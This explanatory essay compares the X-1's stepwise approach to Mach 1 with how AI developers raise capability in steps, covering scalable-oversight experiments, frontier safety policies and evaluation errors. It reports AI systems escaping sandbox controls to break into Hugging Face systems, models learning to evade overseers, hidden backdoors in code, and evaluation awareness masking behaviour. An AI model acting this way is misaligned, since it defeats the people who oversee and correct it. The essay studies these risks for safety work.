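Yeager tested the stabilizer in flight on 14 October and found it very effective in all three trials, the last at an indicated Mach 0.92. He still had some elevator control at these speeds, so the trials were safer than a first attempt at Mach 0.94 would have been. But they could not show that the stabilizer would still work at the slightly higher speeds where he would need it as a backup, so he had to assume that it would.

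Yeager does not seem to have tested that assumption on the record flight. According to Young, Yeager's report does not mention using the stabilizer again after Mach 0.92. As he passed an indicated Mach 0.96, he radioed Ridley that the elevator was effective again. He therefore probably did not steer through the sound barrier with the stabilizer, as is popularly believed. The team might not have let him make the flight without it, but he may not have moved it while crossing the worst region.

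The 1948 flights of the NACA's aircraft gave stronger evidence that the stabilizer mattered. On one flight the pilot needed more and more elevator to hold the nose up, and the elevator reached its limit at Mach 0.93. The nose still tended to drop, and he ended the powered run at a slightly higher speed. On the next flight, with the stabilizer at a different angle, the elevator almost reached its limit at Mach 0.98, but he continued past Mach 1. These results came from the thicker-winged X-1, so the exact speeds may not apply to Yeager's aircraft.

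The return of elevator control also caused a problem. When an X-1 slowed through about Mach 0.97, the elevator became effective again while at the wrong angle for level flight. The NACA found that this disturbed the aircraft every time it decelerated through the region, in one recorded case by about 0.7 g.

### Oversight that weakens as models improve

The closest counterpart to the elevator in AI is a safeguard in which a person or a weaker model reads a stronger model's work and flags anything wrong or dangerous. This safeguard depends on the reviewer understanding the work, which may become harder to judge as the stronger model improves. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question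 before a weaker judge.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent grows. They had language models play games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If *H* is the opponent's rating and *G* is the overseer's, the overseer's expected chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time.

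The researchers compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise, and level off once it played as well as possible. The last column of the table gives their estimates of how likely oversight is to succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

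| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Judges improved; debaters stayed about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
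| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improved; opponents stayed about the same | 9.4% |

These estimates are for nested oversight, which also proceeds in steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Under this formula, smaller steps do not always help. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and overseer and opponent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one stage succeeds about 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, so the overall rate falls to about 6%. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, the overall rate is 50%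 with one stage, about 58% with two, and about 52% with four. In this model, smaller steps help when the game already favours the overseer, and only up to a point.

The percentages in the table are poor predictions for real oversight. Engels and colleagues used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The Backdoor Code estimate also seems to extrapolate well beyond the measurements. Even the strongest attackers in the experiment did not win much more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with 10% success for oversight unless much stronger models follow the same trend. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

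*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites 2024 research in which weaker language models could judge stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the gap in capability became too large. This kind of oversight will probably weaken as the gap grows, at a rate that depends heavily on the task. Engineers know what kind of failure to expect but not the level at which it will become serious, as was the case with the X-1's elevator before October 1947.

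An AI developer would probably find a failure of oversight harder to notice. Yeager knew something was wrong as soon as he pulled the wheel back, but a reviewer who approves flawed work may see nothing unusual. Confirmation bias can make this worse by leading the reviewer to favour evidence for an answer already accepted. Engels and colleagues could count the overseers' failures because they had set up the games and knew who was supposed to be attacking. A developer can similarly plant known flaws in a model's work and check whether reviewers find them. This is the nearest equivalent to pulling the wheel fully back on 8 October, although reviewers may catch planted flaws and still miss the ones a stronger model would produce.

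### A second safeguard that works differently

Strengthening the original safeguard sometimes works. Hood and Allen found that tabs or power assistance could help some aircraft by letting the pilot move the elevator further. Other aircraft remained uncontrollable even with large elevator movements. Replacing an AI reviewer with a slightly better one may have the same limitation, because the review still depends on the reviewer understanding the work.

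The stabilizer's counterpart would be a safeguard that does not depend on anyone recognising harm. For example, a developer could limit which files, networks and accounts a model can use, so that a harmful action fails. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes another approach, for models that carry out a series of actions. It works while the model is in use, without changing its training or relying on debate, and comes with formal guarantees. It draws on conformal methods, which use a sample of earlier cases to limit how often errors occur. Such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the earlier ones. A much stronger model might behave differently enough to break that assumption, so even this kind of safeguard can weaken as models become more capable.

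Two safeguards are not enough if the same improvement in the model defeats both. The X-1's stabilizer lost about two-thirds of its effect near Mach 1 but still gave the pilot enough control. The air also could not adapt to Ridley's plan, whereas a model trying to avoid oversight might learn how both safeguards worked and look for a way around each. A developer would need to test the second safeguard against the stronger model rather than assume that it will hold because its design is different.

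The developer would also need to build the second safeguard in advance. Ridley's remedy took four days because the stabilizer and its motor were already on the aircraft. Replacing that motor with a faster one had kept the X-1 on the ground for three weeks, and designing a new tail would presumably have taken much longer. A developer who discovers at a gate that its reviewers can no longer judge a model's work could face a similarly long delay if it has no second safeguard ready. It would be better to try the safeguard while the reviewers are still reliable enough to check it, as Yeager tried the stabilizer while he still had some use of the elevator.

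Yeager needed the stabilizer only for a narrow range of speeds, because the elevator became effective again at higher speeds. In contrast, the oversight success rates that Engels and colleagues estimated kept falling as the models under oversight became stronger, so AI might need a second safeguard over a much wider range of capability.

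## What AI developers raise in steps, and the checks between steps

AI developers raise capability when they train a stronger model or improve an existing one. They widen access when they let more people use a model or connect it to more computer systems. These are separate processes, though both can happen in steps with tests in between. The Air Force's X-1 team raised speed, which is comparable to capability, but it did not widen access, since Yeager made all of the team's powered flights up to Mach 1.

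### GPT-2 and the fourfold rule

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and misleading news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

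OpenAI had trained all four versions of GPT-2 before it published the first, so its staged release differed from the X-1 programme, even though each version was two to three times the size of the one before. OpenAI could already test the full model in February, and it raised only the level of capability that the public could use. It did not fully control even that, because two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full version in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

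In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. Effective compute counts both the amount of calculation used in training and improvements in method, so a technique that gets the same result from half the calculation doubles effective compute. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks) and better tools.

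The policy tied the tests to consequences. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The UK government called this approach "responsible capability scaling" in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

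Anthropic's fourfold rule resembles the NACA's 1946 plan more than the programme Yeager flew, because Williams and Anthropic both fixed the size of a step before seeing any results. Boyd's team chose each speed after the previous flight and had no list of speeds at which it would have to change the aircraft or stop.

### What triggers a test

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed steps. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports finishing one round of tests three days late in 2024 because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July and sets deadlines for publishing instead. Anthropic must issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must also publish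 a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. Because the deadline runs from a judgement about a model already in use, Anthropic can publish the analysis after taking the step it concerns, though it may well test the model sooner.

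A footnote in the same policy helps to show what was lost with the fourfold rule. In its example, developers use three times as much compute in a year and become three times as efficient with it, so effective compute grows ninefold, and a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold increase would take less than four months. With a test every six months, effective compute would then grow ninefold between tests, compared with threefold at the slower rate. Unlike a fixed schedule, a trigger based on compute makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic's present trigger for new releases can do this too, but only if its staff recognise a significant increase.

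Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first deploying it outside the company. It may skip this for low-risk deployments, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the model need a new assessment only if they have become materially more capable and the change could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. To decide whether a new assessment is needed, Google checks versions of the model after each post-training run, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. It looks at the model's size, origin and scores on general tests, and may run a lighter set of tests for specific dangers.

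OpenAI tests a model both when it improves and when it moves to a new setting. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore built automated tests that could keep up and continued to have experts examine some models in depth. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

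The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeded 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they meet the resulting duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market. Before that, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, for example when training compute reaches a set amount or when more users gain access. OpenAI keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, because its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

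The legal threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to measure and can be known before training starts. It determines which developers have to look for danger, but it doesn't measure danger itself. How often developers test still varies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found rules on the frequency of testing in nine developers' policies, on elicitation in seven and on accountability in 12. These counts cover written promises, and a developer may do more or less in practice.

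### Where the thresholds lie

Developers define most capability thresholds by the harm a model could help cause. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, and for each one the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve existing filters, vetting of trusted users and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
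| The model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
| People rely heavily on the model in high-stakes settings, and it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, and how Anthropic monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
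| The model automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test the model's behaviour and obtain outside review | Make a strong argument that covers users, thieves, insiders and the model itself |

OpenAI uses two capability levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Google has "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and in 2026 it added some lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The EU Code lists similar dangers and adds loss of human control. Developers define their own levels under the Code, but at least one must be above what the model can already do.

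Developers can define the same danger differently. For AI research, one of Anthropic's criteria is that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google's highest level requires a model to do the work of any of its teams improving AI, at roughly the same cost. A model that could do all the work at four times the cost might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

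Google's lower level for AI research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress already well above its historical rate, so a model reaches this level only after it has sped up development. Google also sets earlier "alert thresholds", meant to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's second criterion, a doubling in the rate of progress, can be met if the company either observes the doubling or expects it.

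The thresholds also differ in their burden of proof. A model reaches Google's tracked level for stealth when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Most of the weapons thresholds require a judgement that the model would provide the help described. Both kinds of judgement are difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor, so the safeguard did not depend on a close decision about the threshold.

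An engineer on the X-1 team could read Mach 0.94 from a flight record without deciding whether that speed was dangerous, and the team discussed the danger separately. Most AI thresholds combine the measurement with the judgment about danger. To determine whether a model "significantly helps" a novice make a weapon, testers have to estimate what the model can do and what the novice could have done without it, and decide how much difference is significant.

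### What follows from crossing a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it requires such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The requirements differ because a model that helps criminals is dangerous mainly when they can use it, while a model that can break into well-defended systems on its own may be dangerous during training.

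Google's rules for misuse mainly restrict release. When a model reaches a critical level of capability in weapons or cyberattacks, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before deploying the model outside the company. It can keep developing the model and let its own staff use it without a safety case, provided it judges the security around the model adequate. For critical levels in AI research, Google also needs a safety case for high-risk internal uses, but not for further training. Crossing a threshold therefore does not by itself stop the next increase in capability.

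An intermediate version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a simpler rule, which allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place and a further test had confirmed that the model needed no further safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has no longer promised to meet the standards in the table's last column regardless of what others do. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. The new policy relies more on published arguments, including Anthropic's explanation of why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks.

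OpenAI and Google also take competitors' releases into account when deciding what safeguards to require. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after publicly acknowledging the change and checking that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google may count a release as adding little risk if similar models with weaker protection are already available. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but it means that the safeguards required for a given capability can change even if the model has not, whereas the X-1's risk at Mach 0.94 did not depend on rival aircraft.

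The EU Code goes further than Google's rules by requiring developers that follow it to find the risks acceptable before they proceed with development, as well as before release. The METR count included eight developers with conditions for halting their development plans, so such provisions are common, though not universal.

### Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI's 2026 model Astra is a useful example because the company found a possible threshold crossing before release. The background was an accident in July, when, according to 日本時事新聞, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A capability evaluation can therefore itself be dangerous, much as a flight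 to measure the X-1's stability at a new speed put the pilot at risk.

In August OpenAI's internal tests suggested that Astra might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, this finding and the July accident led OpenAI to delay some training. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules at the time, so the 2025 framework may soon no longer describe its practice.

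After more tests, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The designation meant Astra needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

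This order of events shows a problem with any threshold that applies during development. A developer can discover that a model has Critical capability only by training it to that level and then testing it. Unless the required safeguards are already in place, the model will have that capability without them for some time. OpenAI shortened this period by acting in August, on evidence that Astra might cross the threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a check during training, when the model's capability increases.

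The later gates concern where OpenAI uses the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside isolation, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, it runs more tests, hires outside testers for the most capable models and reviews alerts from the period of staff use. Astra has since become available to the public, but OpenAI set out this sequence only in November, so it is unclear how closely Astra followed it.

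Anthropic handled a similar ability without a formal threshold. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and judged that general release was too dangerous. In April 2026 it took the smaller step of giving the model only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its abilities, not because the policy required it.

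This was closer to how Boyd's team worked than to following a rule fixed in advance. It also shows the weakness of relying on judgement. OpenAI's framework committed it to strengthening safeguards for a model like Astra, whereas Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview widely without crossing any of its own thresholds.

### Looking for AI's Mach number

Engineers could tell from the X-1's Mach number which kind of airflow to expect, and Yeager could raise it, hold it steady or reduce it during a flight. The danger also depended on altitude, the load on the wings and the angle of the stabilizer.

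OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested in November that developers use perplexity as a shared measure for AI models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the actual tokens in a passage had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. One that always gave it a probability of one-fifth would have a perplexity of 5.

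A week later, OpenAI's leaders based a proposal on this measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI regards perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where to set the first limit.

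Perplexity has some of the advantages of Mach number. It is continuous, takes little compute to calculate, and can be compared between models if developers use the same text and allow for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. But it is much less closely related to danger. Two models could predict general text equally well and differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model a better hacker without improving its perplexity. OpenAI seems to recognise part of this problem in its proposal, because the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which developers would have to measure in some other way.

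Developers also track capability by benchmark scores, which measure a model's performance on a fixed set of questions rather than the compute used to train it. A score stops being informative when models get nearly everything right, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in biology. Researchers at METR have measured the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert needs for them. They found in 2025 that the task length at which leading models succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This scale has no upper limit, but the tasks were mostly in software.

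The size of a step depends on the measure. At the growth rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute would increase about 3.6 times in the seven months that task length takes to double, so a fourfold step in compute would correspond to roughly a doubling in task length. The same step looks modest on one scale and large on the other, and neither scale would reveal a sudden gain in a specific ability such as designing toxins. The NACA and the Army, by contrast, both measured the X-1's steps in Mach number, so they could agree that an increase of 0.03 was smaller than one of 0.06.

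### A new aircraft at each step

Engineers raised the X-1's speed in steps using the same aircraft. Its wings and tail were the same at Mach 0.92 and Mach 1.06, and when the team changed the stabilizer motor, everyone knew what was different. AI developers often train the next model on different data, with new methods and more compute. That model is more like a new, faster aircraft, and results from its predecessor apply only as far as the two are alike. Even results from the NACA's X-1 might not apply exactly to the Air Force's, because the NACA's had thicker wings.

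Some new versions of an AI model come from further training of an existing one, which is more like modifying an aircraft than building a new one. Google relies on this continuity when it reassesses a later version only after a material change. However, OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

A model in training passes through intermediate levels of capability, just as an accelerating aircraft passes through intermediate speeds. Developers can save a copy at any point and test it for as long as they like, which is why Anthropic's 2023 policy could require tests partway through a training run. This gives them an advantage over the X-1's engineers, who had only a few minutes of powered flight at a time. The size of the jump between two tested models therefore depends partly on how often developers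 choose to test.

People may become able to do more with a saved model, even though the model itself does not change, if someone finds a better way to prompt it, connects it to new software, or lets it work on a problem for longer. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the kinds of tools and extra computing that people are likely to add, and by considering how capabilities might improve after its assessment. An aircraft's performance can also improve after its test flights, but usually someone has to modify the aircraft. Users can raise an AI model's effective capability without access to its internals, and the developer may learn of it only afterwards.

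### Capability and access

Widening access can mean giving the model to more people or connecting it to more systems and data. OpenAI does both when it moves a model from research to staff use. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and some of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The model may be no more capable than before, but its mistakes can now affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products.

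Developers can also increase the number of users gradually. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI also reserves some abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for experts it has vetted. Google considers the scale of a deployment separately from capability, reasoning that a small, private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one.

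More users can reveal failures that testers would miss. Suppose a model fails dangerously at random, on average once in every 100,000 uses. In 10,000 test uses, the developer would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. In a million uses, the failure would almost certainly appear, probably about ten times. Widening access in steps could therefore expose the problem while the number of failures was still small. This calculation assumes that new users behave like earlier ones, which may be its least realistic part. Early users are often staff or trusted partners, whereas a public release also reaches people trying to make the model cause harm.

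Releasing a model slowly would not help much with a danger that depends on capability alone. Models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, with no customers involved, so a slow release would not have prevented the break-in. Holding back a training run, meanwhile, does not reveal how large numbers of people will use a model that already exists.

The X-1's flights can inform decisions about training, such as OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run until it had better safeguards, because the developer is choosing whether to go to a level that nobody has tried. The flights provide no evidence about release decisions, such as releasing GPT-2 in four sizes or giving Mythos Preview to selected companies. An airliner's entry into service would be a closer comparison for those, since faults too rare to appear in test flights can emerge once hundreds of aircraft are flying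 every day.

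## The difference between the measured level and the true level

A team that raises speed or capability in steps needs to know how large each step was. On 10 October 1947, the X-1's cockpit gauge showed less than a third of the actual increase in Yeager's speed since his previous flight. The NACA's engineers found the error within days because they could check the gauge against physical quantities that did not depend on it. AI developers face more kinds of measurement error and have fewer ways to check for them.

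### The two corrections to Mach 0.94

At the top of that flight, Yeager's gauge read Mach 0.94. According to Young, the engineers first corrected this to a true Mach number of 0.957, then worked through the weekend on the data and arrived at 0.997. The second correction put Yeager about two miles an hour below the speed of sound, rather than about 28. Many people on both teams believed he had already passed the speed of sound.

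The correction also changed the size of the step. The gauge had shown an increase of 0.015 since 8 October, but the true increase was 0.052, about three and a half times as large. With the engineers' first correction, the step would have been 0.012, even smaller than the gauge showed. Anyone relying on that correction would have concluded that the programme was still advancing slowly.

The earlier flights did not clearly indicate that the gauge's error would be so large. It had read about 0.025 too low on 4 September, 0.04 too low on 3 October and 0.02 too low on 8 October, so the error was smallest on the fastest of these flights. Adding the 8 October error to the reading of 0.94 gives 0.96, almost the same as the first corrected figure. Young does not explain how the engineers made that correction, but they would have got a similar figure by assuming that the error had not changed.

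Even the 0.997 figure is less precise than it looks, because the calibration was accurate only to plus or minus 0.04 above Mach 1 and probably not much better just below it. Still, Yeager's loss of elevator control fits 0.997 better than 0.957, because the NACA later found that the elevator was least effective at a true Mach 0.99, though that finding came from the X-1 with the thicker tail.

The error also affected the NACA's recommended limit of an indicated Mach 0.96 for the next flight. If the gauge was off by as much as on 10 October, the true speed at that reading would be Mach 1.02, so Yeager could have flown faster than sound without exceeding the limit. The engineers already had the figure of 0.997 and presumably knew this, but the limit had to be a number Yeager could read in the cockpit.

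### Why the gauge read low

A Mach gauge compares two pressures. A forward-facing tube brings air to rest, which gives the total pressure, *p*ₜ. Small holes in the side of the tube pick up the static pressure, *p*ₛ, which should equal the pressure of the undisturbed air. Below the speed of sound, the Mach number is √(5[(*p*ₜ/*p*ₛ)^(2/7) − 1]). At Mach 0.997, the total pressure is about 1.89 times the static pressure. If the holes pick up a static pressure about 7% too high, the ratio falls to about 1.77, and the gauge shows Mach 0.94.

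Milton McLaughlin explained the source of this error in a paper for the NACA's conference on the X-1 (1948). An aircraft pushes on the air ahead of it and raises the pressure there, so instruments mounted just in front of it do not measure undisturbed air. The X-1 had two tubes on booms, one in front of the wing and one in front of the nose. McLaughlin gave the error on the wing boom as about 1% of the difference between the total and static pressures at Mach 0.7 to 0.8. The error began to grow at about Mach 0.87 and reached about 8% just above Mach 1.

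Yeager's gauge used the nose boom, which was less accurate. Its error grew from about 6% at low Mach numbers to 15% at about Mach 1.07, then dropped almost to zero as the shock wave in front of the nose moved back past the holes. This probably explains why the needle fluctuated briefly at 0.98 on 14 October and then went off the scale. The gauge was least accurate at the speeds where the X-1's behaviour was changing fastest and the pilot most needed to know his speed.

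McLaughlin's team first suspected the tube, which had a bulge behind the static holes. Engineers at Langley built one without the bulge and tested it on a falling bomb-shaped body, where its readings showed no large jumps. But on the X-1 it gave essentially the same errors as the old tube, so the aircraft itself had to be the cause. The static holes on the nose boom were less than three feet in front of the fuselage. McLaughlin calculated that a longer boom, with the holes 7.8 feet in front, would reduce the low-speed error to 2%, and model tests suggested it would then stay about that small up to Mach 1.

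### Sources of error in AI tests

The X-1's gauge had one main error, and up to about Mach 1.07 that error always made it read low. An AI test can have several errors at once, and some may make the measured level too high while others make it too low.

| Source of error | What happens | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing best with reliable performance | A score shows that the model can succeed, but not that it will succeed every time | Reliability looks too high |
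| Weak elicitation | Testers fail to bring out the model's full ability | Ability looks too low |
| Benchmark contamination | The model met the questions or answers during training | Ability looks too high |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises a test and behaves differently | Behaviour looks too safe, or ability too low |
| Training on the evidence | Training changes what a monitor reads without removing the behaviour it looks for | Bad behaviour looks too rare |

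### Best performance and reliable performance

Many AI benchmarks are designed to find the hardest problems a model can solve. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they built the exam because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. Such a benchmark measures a model's ceiling rather than its floor, which is what the model can do every time.

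*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured the floor with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants that needed the same skill. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

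If a model answers a question correctly on *c* of the six attempts, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83% on a single try, and any four of its attempts include at least one success, but the chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or one in three. For a whole group, Kelly and colleagues multiplied these chances across the four questions, which gives the chance that all 16 sampled answers are correct.

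| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Astra's and Opus 5.5's scores are less than seven percentage points apart on a single try but more than 29 apart when every try must be correct. All four models have nearly the same ceiling.

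A developer also cannot work out the floor from the single-try score. If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance on every attempt, it would be right 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A developer can distinguish these two kinds of question only by asking each one repeatedly. Similarly, the NACA would have learned more about how much its results varied from Williams's plan for eight successful flights at each speed than from the Army's one or two.

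These figures probably make the models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed. Four people each tried the original question in every group, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. They did not answer all the variants four times, so there is no human score to compare with the last column.

The score that matters at a gate depends on what the developer is testing. Someone using a model to break into a computer can often keep trying. If the model succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, so a single-try score would understate the danger. A model that reviews another model's actions for danger may need to be right every time. If it is right 95% of the time, it has only a 44% chance of judging 16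 actions correctly in a row, so a single-try score would overstate the protection it provides.

### Tests that understate ability

Kelly and colleagues showed how much elicitation can matter by changing only the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. With no such reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash was right all 16 times on 8.0% of groups, compared with 44.7% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest effort.

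A developer could not measure this effect once and correct for it in later tests, because it varied by model and by subject. GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 percentage points at low effort, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18. Gemini 4 Carbon at low effort lost 42.4 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but only 3.1 on questions about images. The NACA had a milder version of this problem when the gauge's error changed between 8 and 10 October.

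Safeguards can hide ability too. Claude Opus 5.5's provider blocked 1.6% of its answers for safety reasons, although the questions were harmless. Counting the blocked answers as correct would raise its score for answering correctly every time from 63.0% to 67.4%. Refusals would presumably be much more common in a test about biological weapons. Unless the developer tests a version that does not refuse, a low score may reflect only the safeguard, which somebody might later get around.

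Extra effort can show that an earlier result was too low, but not that the new result is the maximum. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), for example, relied on three kinds of sabotage test to support its claim that the company's models were poor at deception on complex tasks, but acknowledged, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." This seriously weakened the argument, because low scores were the evidence for safety, and poor elicitation also produces low scores.

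### Test questions seen in training

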